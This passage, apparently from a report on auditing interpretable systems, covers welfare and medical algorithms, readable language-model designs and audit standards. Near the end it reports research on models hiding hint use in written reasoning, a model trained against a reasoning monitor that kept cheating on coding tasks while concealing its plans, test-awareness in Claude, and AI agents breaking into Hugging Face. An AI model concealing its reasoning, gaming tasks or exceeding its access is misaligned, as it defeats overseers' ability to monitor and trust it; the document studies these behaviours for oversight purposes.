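The difference matters because of a rule for kidney transplants, explained in *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations* (Poff, 2022), a proposal for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy. A hospital can register an adult at any level of kidney function, but waiting time starts only when the patient's estimate falls to 20 or below, or when dialysis begins. Patients with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. With the multiplier, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 to reach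 that threshold.

Anyone could read this rule, since researchers had published it in medical journals and calculators asked users to choose between "Black" and "Not Black". According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the developers fitted the equation to 9,254 people from ten studies and tested it on 3,896 others. They kept race in the equation because Black participants had higher creatinine on average than White participants with the same measured kidney function. An earlier equation from 1999 had a similar multiplier (1.210, according to HCPLive, 2026) and came from a study with 197 Black participants.

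Critics objected that the Black participants in these studies did not represent Black Americans, and that the researchers lacked full data on diet, medication and other influences on creatinine. They also pointed out that a choice between "Black" and "Not Black" does not account for people of mixed ancestry. A reader could raise the last objection from the formula alone, but had to examine the original studies to find the other two.

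Researchers took longer to measure how the multiplier affected patients. Poff cites a 2020 study that recalculated Black patients' results without it. A third of those already diagnosed with kidney disease moved to a more severe stage, and the results of 64 patients fell from above 20 to 20 or below. The recalculation needed only existing records and a calculator, so a hospital could have done something similar in 2009.

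Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020, when campaigners were questioning the use of race in medical formulas generally. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race. By then, race multipliers had been in use for about 22 years, and the 1.159 multiplier for 12. OPTN banned race-based estimates from its own policies, effective 27 July 2022, and later gave hospitals a year to correct the waiting times of Black patients.

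OPTN reported that hospitals corrected the waiting times of 6,103 patients in the first six months, by a median of 1.7 years. By July 2023, 491 of those patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor. The American Kidney Fund describes a later study in which the total exceeded 21,000 and the change was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients.

The multiplier was not a simple mistake, however, because removing race changed who bears the error. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in diabetes, notes that the 2021 equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others. The task force chose the new equation partly because its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group, so it was judging consequences as well as accuracy. As with the asthma rule, good accuracy on the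 available data did not settle whether doctors should use the formula for a particular decision. The developers had checked the estimate, but for years few people looked at what happened to patients near a threshold.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how much paid help disabled people could receive at home under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by diagnosis and interview answers, with a set number of hours for each group. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, compared with up to 48 or 56 under the earlier programmes.

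Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, describe Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy whose allowance fell from 56 hours to 32 although his condition had not changed. Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 members faced cuts.

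The algorithm was a flowchart of about 20 pages that used some 60 items from the interview. A specialist could follow it by hand. Most of the people who lost hours did not know it existed, and the nurses they asked blamed the computer. According to a Midpage case summary (2017), the claimants alleged that the state's official notice of the new regulations never mentioned the new method. De Liban told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

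Ethel Jacobs, an elderly member of the programme, sued in federal court, and the case went to trial in October 2016. At De Liban's request, the tool's designer, Brant Fries, worked out Jacobs's category by hand from an assessment report. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. The company that installed the tool had used a version that ignored problems with diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. These faults lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020).

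Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of the people on the programme. He did not accept that the omission was an error, because New York used the same version. The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was a mistake.

A program can depart from the simple rule it is meant to follow. In this case, the program that calculated people's hours differed from the flowchart on paper, so someone could have read the flowchart correctly and never found the fault. The fault affected so many people that working through a few dozen cases by hand and comparing the results with the program's would probably have exposed it. Before using the new tool, the department could also have run it on existing members and looked into the largest cuts.

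Some other oddities came from the rule or from how assessors applied it. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored three instead of four on a single item.

Individual appeals did little to expose any of this. At one point, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. The courts also concentrated on procedure, and did not need to decide whether the hours were right. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected the claim that the state's programme lacked ascertainable standards, but ruled against the state on the notice it had given Jacobs. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), summarised by Justia, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary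 order for seven other claimants, who alleged average cuts of 43%. In May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm until the department adopted it with proper public notice.

Arkansas then switched to a technically simpler system, but De Liban reports that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

### One year's income spread over 26 fortnights

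Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used average earnings to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits. Recipients had reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office held their earnings for the whole year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, an automated system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the average for a fortnight was above the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the government presumed that it had overpaid them and demanded the money back.

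Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the other half, would have earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the figures simple, this example assumes a full benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
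| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

The government would demand 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. If the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have been right. But almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from them, according to data that the government later gave to a public inquiry. ANU Reporter describes this finding in an article on the work of Peter Whiteford, the inquiry's expert on social policy. So the government already held the data it needed to test the scheme's assumption that earnings were stable.

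Officials were also familiar with averaging. The inquiry found that the department had previously used it "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Robodebt made it the sole basis for many debts and left recipients to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Someone who inspected only the formula would have seen a familiar calculation and missed the danger, which came from how the government used it.

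Outsiders noticed the scheme's central fault quickly, but the scheme ran for almost three years after the fault was public knowledge. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The government continued the scheme until November 2019. That month, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, a court declared with the government's agreement that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

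In July 2023, the Royal Commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A small trial before the scheme expanded would have shown this. Officials could have obtained the payslips for a few hundred proposed debts and counted how many debts were real.

### Rules that people can obtain

A simple rule helps outside critics only if they can obtain it. In 2011, Idaho introduced a tool for setting home-care budgets. Brown and colleagues explain that an assessor used a form to score how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then typed the scores into a program that calculated a budget. The process was straightforward, but the state would not give people a copy of the form or let them see all their results.

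More than 4,000 people joined a class action. The court found that Idaho had developed the tool from a small, unrepresentative set of data and that copying so much information by hand created a "high likelihood of human error". The state knew that the tool needed yearly updates to reflect current costs but had not made them. It also had no procedure for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. A reader of the formula might have suspected that its prices were out of date, but the other faults lay in the data and in how the state ran the programme.

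The cases differ in how far people could read the rules before a challenge:

| Rule | Who could read it | What led to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney multiplier | Anyone, from journals and calculators | Criticism by researchers and doctors, then a task force |
| Arkansas flowchart | Specialists, but few members knew of it | Lawsuits, advocacy and press coverage |
| Idaho budget tool | State officials | A class action |
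| Robodebt average | Officials at first, then the public by late 2016 | Public criticism, then lawsuits |

Because the kidney rule was published, researchers could examine it, measure its effects and propose a replacement without suing anyone, but publication did not ensure that they did so quickly. The published multiplier lasted much longer than any of the three benefit rules, perhaps because patients seldom knew that it had delayed their care, while people in Arkansas noticed immediately when a carer stopped coming. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of publication from that of how visible the harm was.

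The timing of a rule's publication may matter as much as whether it is published. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* contrasts Arkansas with Missouri, which created a similar assessment for long-term care. Arkansas coded its assessment and introduced it without input from the people affected. In Missouri, according to Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*, advocates and beneficiaries worked to stop a bad algorithm before it took effect.

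A dispute in Nebraska shows that people who can see their own results can challenge specific errors and still lose. The state uses a tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas algorithm, to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. In January 2026 a claimant named Nicholas Bessey told a hearing that his assessment contained wrongly scored answers about his race, his Medicaid status and the hours of unpaid help he received. The order against him still called the tool "a more accurate assessment of need" than its predecessor, according to a court petition from the National Health Law Program (2026).

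By the end of that month, the state had closed 107 appeals without reversing a decision, though it says it had adjusted some assessments before the hearings. An individual can spot a wrong answer on a form, but they would need results from many people to show that the tool sets budgets too low. On 31 August, after a lawsuit and wider concerns, Nebraska announced that it would invite proposals from vendors (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals in light of concerns*).

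### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was also a readable system for welfare decisions, but the city looked hard for its faults and stopped using it within months. It used an additive model to score applications for benefits. Those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications.

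Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid close substitutes such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, knowing that these might reflect caseworkers' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

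The city invited criticism from early on. Its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to stop using age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

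The city then ran the model on real applications from the previous year, and investigators checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives more detailed results for the original model by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
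|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, a model generally can't give them equal results on all of these measures, so the city had to choose which to equalise, and it couldn't make that choice by reading the model.

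The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, roughly the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not. For people with a Western nationality, it did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not examined.

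In spring 2023 the city listed Smart Check in a public register of algorithms and began a pilot that scored nearly 1,600 applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, as might be expected with a model trained mostly on suspicious cases.

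The city gives a more favourable account in its own overview on Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published figures can't fully settle the disagreement, because privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The official in charge ended the pilot in November 2023.

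Smart Check was easy to read, and the city disclosed its code and documents to journalists as soon as they asked. The journalists could build an imaginary applicant and see how the score changed. But people found the important faults by counting errors by group. Nationality and gender were not among the 15 facts, so the model had no curve for either, and a reader could have studied every curve without seeing the bias. Chang and colleagues' warning about inputs that stand in for other inputs applies here.

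It is also unclear whether readability prompted the testing. A few years earlier, an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to the fall of the Dutch government, after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. This gave Amsterdam a strong reason to be careful, which may explain both the readable model and the tests. The city had previously used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Dutch cities first used the scorecard more than 20 years ago, long before the Smart Check tests, and it would have been at least as easy to read as Smart Check.

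The city estimates that the testing cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Close scrutiny prevented a faulty model from spreading, but it did not give applicants a fairer process, because when the city dropped the model it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

### Why the failures can't be counted against readable rules

This section includes the Arkansas and Idaho systems, Robodebt and the kidney multiplier because something went wrong with them. People rarely write reports about scorecards that have worked adequately for 20 years. Cases chosen this way can't show that readable systems fail more often or get less scrutiny than opaque ones.

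Suppose public agencies run 1,000 readable systems and 100 opaque ones, and 2% of each kind fail badly. Someone who collects the failures will find 20 readable systems and two opaque ones, even though the two kinds are equally reliable. The collection will be even more lopsided if faults in readable systems are easier to prove. In court, De Liban could ask an expert to recalculate Jacobs's category, which would have revealed much less if the system had been a large neural network.

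Agencies have also neglected to test other kinds of system. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a machine-learning model for detecting benefit fraud only after journalists and the data protection authority investigated it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

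The failures support a narrower claim, that people checked these rules less than the risk warranted. Each rule affected thousands of people, and someone could have tested it much earlier with little effort. The records contain much less evidence about why nobody did. Australia's government wanted to recover money, and Arkansas officials defended their algorithm as more objective than nurses. Neither of these is the false reassurance that critics of interpretable design worry about.

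A fair comparison would start with a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew which had failed, then record what testing each one received and what errors later emerged. Public registers like the Dutch one could supply this list if they also include the hand-written rules that AI laws often leave out.

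## Language models built to be readable

A language model computes each word it writes from millions or billions of learned numbers, so it is much harder to read than a benefits formula that fits on a page. Some developers have still tried to build models that people can read. One approach sends the text through a layer of named concepts. Another removes most of the network's connections so that a person can trace the rest.

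### Concept layers

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents CB-LLM, a language model that classifies texts through a concept bottleneck. An earlier design had to query GPT-4 several times per text, which limited it to about 250 texts. CB-LLM doesn't need these queries and can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Its makers report that it is as accurate as its opaque counterpart and list "faithful explanations" among its advantages.

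CB-LLM can also write text, using an additional side channel of unnamed values. According to Gao and colleagues, the makers use adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from this channel. One part of the system is trained to recover the concepts from the unnamed values, and the rest is trained to prevent this. If the training works, the side channel holds no copy of a concept's old value that could counteract a change from "positive" to "negative".

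This precaution makes the concepts easier to control, but the side channel still carries everything the concepts leave out. A reader may learn why a passage sounds positive without learning why it makes a particular claim. The training also shows only that one adversary failed to recover the concepts, and a stronger one might succeed. Gao and colleagues describe the design in their survey but do not retest it.

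In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a more ambitious design. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts. About 33,000 "known" concepts have labels that the company supplied in training. The model learned about 100,000 "discovered" concepts by itself, and a residual holds whatever is left. The score for each possible token is a sum:

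score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

Because the model's last step only adds up the concepts' contributions, anyone running it can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score. But an ordinary neural network sets the concept values, so a reader can see that "clinical tone" raised a word's score but not why the network gave that concept its value.

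Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, on average across seven benchmarks, although it was trained with less computation. It also detected its known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. The company also tested whether the model bypasses its concepts, because editing them would achieve little if it meant "nudging a side channel while the real work happens elsewhere". It found that the concepts supplied over 84% of the contribution to token scores, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

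The 84% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small residual can still decide a close choice. Here is an invented example:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| From the concepts | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| From the residual | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total score | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The concepts supply 89% of the score for A and 84% of the score for B. They favour A, but the model writes B. Removing the residual is a better test because it would reveal such reversals. But a benchmark score can stay about the same while many individual answers change, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Counting the answers that stay the same, as Debot and Marra do for image models, would reveal these changes.

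Both of the company's tests also count discovered concepts, which make up about three-quarters of the total, as part of the readable structure. Guide Labs' follow-up, *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), reports thousands that make sense to people. One responds to British spelling, another to "you" in six languages and another to broken text encoding. But a discovered concept helps a reader only after someone has worked out what it means. Until then, it is much like an unnamed value in a side channel. The announcement does not report what happens when the discovered concepts are switched off as well, which would show how far the model relies on the concepts people named.

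Guide Labs has also tested steering. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company starts from a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices, traces the output to particular concepts and training documents, and then suppresses those concepts while the model writes.

Successful steering is weaker evidence that a concept has the right name. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show that this can happen but not how often.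 The result may not apply to Steerling's choice of the next token, because its concepts affect the token scores by simple addition. But each token it writes becomes input to the opaque part of the network.

The easiest outside response to find is a short forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, which offers an argument but no test. In it, a sceptical reader objects that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. This is too strong, because the concept values help determine the score of every token. A more modest version is harder to dismiss. The opaque part of the network may effectively select a word and then set whatever concept values produce it. The concepts would then describe the text without explaining why the model produced it, and they could still score well on the detection test.

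Outsiders could investigate some of this, because Guide Labs has published the model's weights and anyone with suitable hardware can switch parts of the model off. But Guide Labs did not release the training code with them, so outsiders cannot easily retrain the model with meaningless concept names, the comparison that revealed flaws in many image models.

### Networks with few connections

OpenAI took a different approach in November 2025. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a single weight can take part in many unrelated calculations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers then chose narrow tasks and, for each, searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or similarly small units) that could still do the task. They call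 this set a circuit. During the search, they held every node outside the circuit at its average value.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The researchers also tested whether the network could reach the answer another way by disabling the circuit and leaving the rest running. Performance fell severely, so the network had no equally good backup.

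Outsiders have tested this work closely. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced most of the main result. The sparse models' circuits looked interpretable and were usually smaller, although the size advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. However, Drori found that the circuits often did not work the same way as the full model.

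One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could get these right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works if both names are male. The full model was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used the second method and got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

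Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" with the same accuracy took about ten nodes. In other circuits, nodes had different meanings than they had in the full model. For example, one node picked out questions only in the circuit.

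The search can mislead because it rewards any small set of nodes that gives the right answers. A commenter on the post explains that someone who disables enough nodes can choose them so that the effects of disabling them combine to give almost any desired result. Drori identified another mechanism, which is that these networks rescale their activity before producing an answer, so disabling most nodes magnifies the activity of the rest. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

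OpenAI's test of disabling the circuit would not catch this problem, because a node can be essential to the full model but do a different job there. The commenter suggests disabling random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

Drori's results don't fully carry over to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set disabled nodes to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller. Drori later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

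Later evidence is more favourable to sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on stories, and another ordinary model as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable, but a figure for all weights would then mostly reflect how many are zero.

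Leo Gao, whose OpenAI team developed the method, writes in a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the team will probably never use the method to train leading models directly. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. One way to avoid this cost might be to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. An examiner could then use the sparse model to study the ordinary one, but would also have to check the translation.

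### Written reasoning

Many ordinary language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, but the models' design doesn't guarantee that it includes everything that influenced the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 leading models multiple-choice questions with planted hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

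That figure overstates how often the models failed to report a hint that influenced them, because it includes trials in which a model ignored the hint and answered correctly. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the question was leading, and when Mehta told the models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported one 68.2% of the time.

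Training that targets the reasoning people read can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but largely stopped revealing its plans.

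### Ordinary neurons may be readable too

The case for special architectures rests partly on the belief that ordinary networks are unreadable. Researchers long thought that a typical neuron responded to many unrelated things, so many turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate the activity of many neurons into cleaner features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this extra step may be unnecessary, because researchers can describe a model's activity just as sparsely using its ordinary neurons.

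Stronger claims followed in autumn 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's piece, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. They also described a neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which someone who knew only its main role would miss.

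These findings weaken the case for using a special architecture just to get readable units. They also mean auditors may be able to read more of the models people already use. But auditors can understand the units without understanding how they combine, and sparse models still have far fewer connections to trace. The study of single weights also found weights in ordinary models much harder to explain. The commenter on Drori's post suspected that some recent neuron research has the same problem with misleading circuits, but had not checked.

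### How much scrutiny each kind gets

Leading opaque models receive much more testing than Steerling-8B. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model describes Claude's internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The tool found cases in which the activity indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test without saying so. Because nothing in the tool's training directly rewards faithful descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

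Outsiders can test leading models easily too. Mehta, who works at Adobe, ran more than 9,000 trials on 11 of them through a single commercial service.

Differences in size and use probably explain most of this gap. Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with models from 2023, so a search for sophisticated evaluation awareness would make little sense. The model also has few users. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs a version trained to follow instructions, but in June the platform was available only by invitation, as a research preview. An opaque model of the same size from a similar company would probably also attract little outside testing.

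How widely a model is used does not fully explain how much scrutiny it receives. OpenAI's sparse transformers are laboratory models with no customers, but Drori published a critical replication within about three months. OpenAI had released its code, and many researchers were already interested in circuits. Steerling-8B is closer to a product, and Guide Labs advertises its readability to customers as an advantage over "black boxes". There is no evidence that describing the model as readable has discouraged anyone from testing it, and its small number of users is enough to explain the lack of attention. That explanation will become less convincing if Guide Labs opens the platform to everyone.

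## What audits of interpretable systems should require

Guide Labs tested whether Steerling-8B bypasses its concepts, but it chose the tests itself, and no rule required it to run any. An audit standard would set the tests and pass marks before anyone saw the results. Known failures suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The same outcome tests, overall and by group, for every kind of model | Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged some groups more often, although it had no input for nationality or gender |
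| A written claim about what the readable part does | A bird classifier appears to decide by 22 concepts but also uses 500 unnamed values |
| Tests of whether the output depends on the readable part | Image models stay accurate when random strings replace their concepts |
| An attack on the display as well as the output | A prototype network matches a bird's head to a stomach and still names the right species |
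| A trial of whether the intended users catch planted errors | People who can see a price model's weights correct its inflated price for an odd flat less |
| A named person who has read each rule, with a review date | Idaho went on using a home-care tool without the yearly cost updates it needed |

### How each requirement would work

Audits must apply the same outcome tests to every architecture because seeing inside a model does little to replace them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates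 more than deeper access did. These classifiers were artificial and had only five inputs, so the result may not hold for real systems. But it suggests that even when a readable scorecard gives an auditor complete access, the auditor still has to do most of the work of measuring unfairness.

The written claim gives the auditor something definite to test. A March 2025 draft of the international specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a rationale as the information on which a system bases its decision. It defines a justification as information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, a bone spur in an x-ray could justify a severe arthritis grade even if the network based the grade on something else in the image. A maker who sells a model as interpretable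 by design is promising rationales, so the claim should say so. It should also list every route by which information can bypass the readable part of the model, and estimate how often the answer would change without each route.

To test whether a model uses its concepts, auditors should replace them with irrelevant ones after switching off any side channel. Otherwise the model could stay accurate by sending information around the concepts. This test requires retraining, so the maker has to supply the training code or retrain the model under supervision. An easier test is to give each patient another patient's concept values, leave everything else unchanged and check that the answers get much worse.

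*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar checks for research on the inner workings of neural networks, such as scrambling the labels and checking that the results get worse. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. An audit standard should therefore require auditors to replace or shuffle the concepts and specify how they should do it.

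Audits should also set the pass mark for replacement carefully. Tapli and colleagues' repaired model lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy with random words. A rule that accuracy must fall noticeably would pass this model, even though the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Requiring a model to lose at least half of that advantage would be stricter, but no study has validated this or any other threshold.

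Testers should audit the display by looking for inputs that change the displayed reasons but not the answer, and for inputs that do the reverse. *Model Science* (2025) proposes graded levels of evaluation. Its level 5 assumes an attacker with full access to the model, as anyone who publishes a readable model should.

A system's developer may also try to deceive its auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that companies can manipulate explanations to hide discrimination and can selectively alter the outputs that an outside auditor sees. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell a classifier's real response from one the developer had taken from a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task. Auditors therefore need to run their own copy of the model and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the model may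 change during the audit, as Facebook's algorithm did without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on the platform.

The named reader should sign for each rule, weight or curve, and explain any that look odd. If nobody can honestly sign for all 4,000 terms of a model, its maker should not advertise it as readable.

These requirements will not work if the auditor has too little authority. *Can AI be Auditable?* argues that auditors need independence, competence, access to proprietary information and a way to tell the public what they find. Goyal and colleagues describe a weak review that took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

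### What existing standards cover

Standards bodies already recognise some of these problems. The contents page of the ISO/IEC draft lists a section on evaluating a system's explanations and an annex on concerns such as over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. But the specification is meant to describe methods and help people choose among them, so an auditor would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

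*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a July draft from the American standards agency NIST, proposes a default list of what a model's public documentation should contain. It recommends reporting evaluation results and how the owner monitors the model. Its entry on interpretability covers "any efforts" to make the model's outputs understandable, but doesn't require evidence that those efforts worked. That entry is optional, as are those for third-party evaluation, robustness and results by subgroup.

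The draft allows anyone to write a stricter version that makes optional entries compulsory and adds new ones. A group of hospitals could write most of the six requirements into a version for medical models and require it when buying them. The draft's list for datasets also suggests recording who reviewed the documentation's accuracy and when, which is close to the idea of a named reader.

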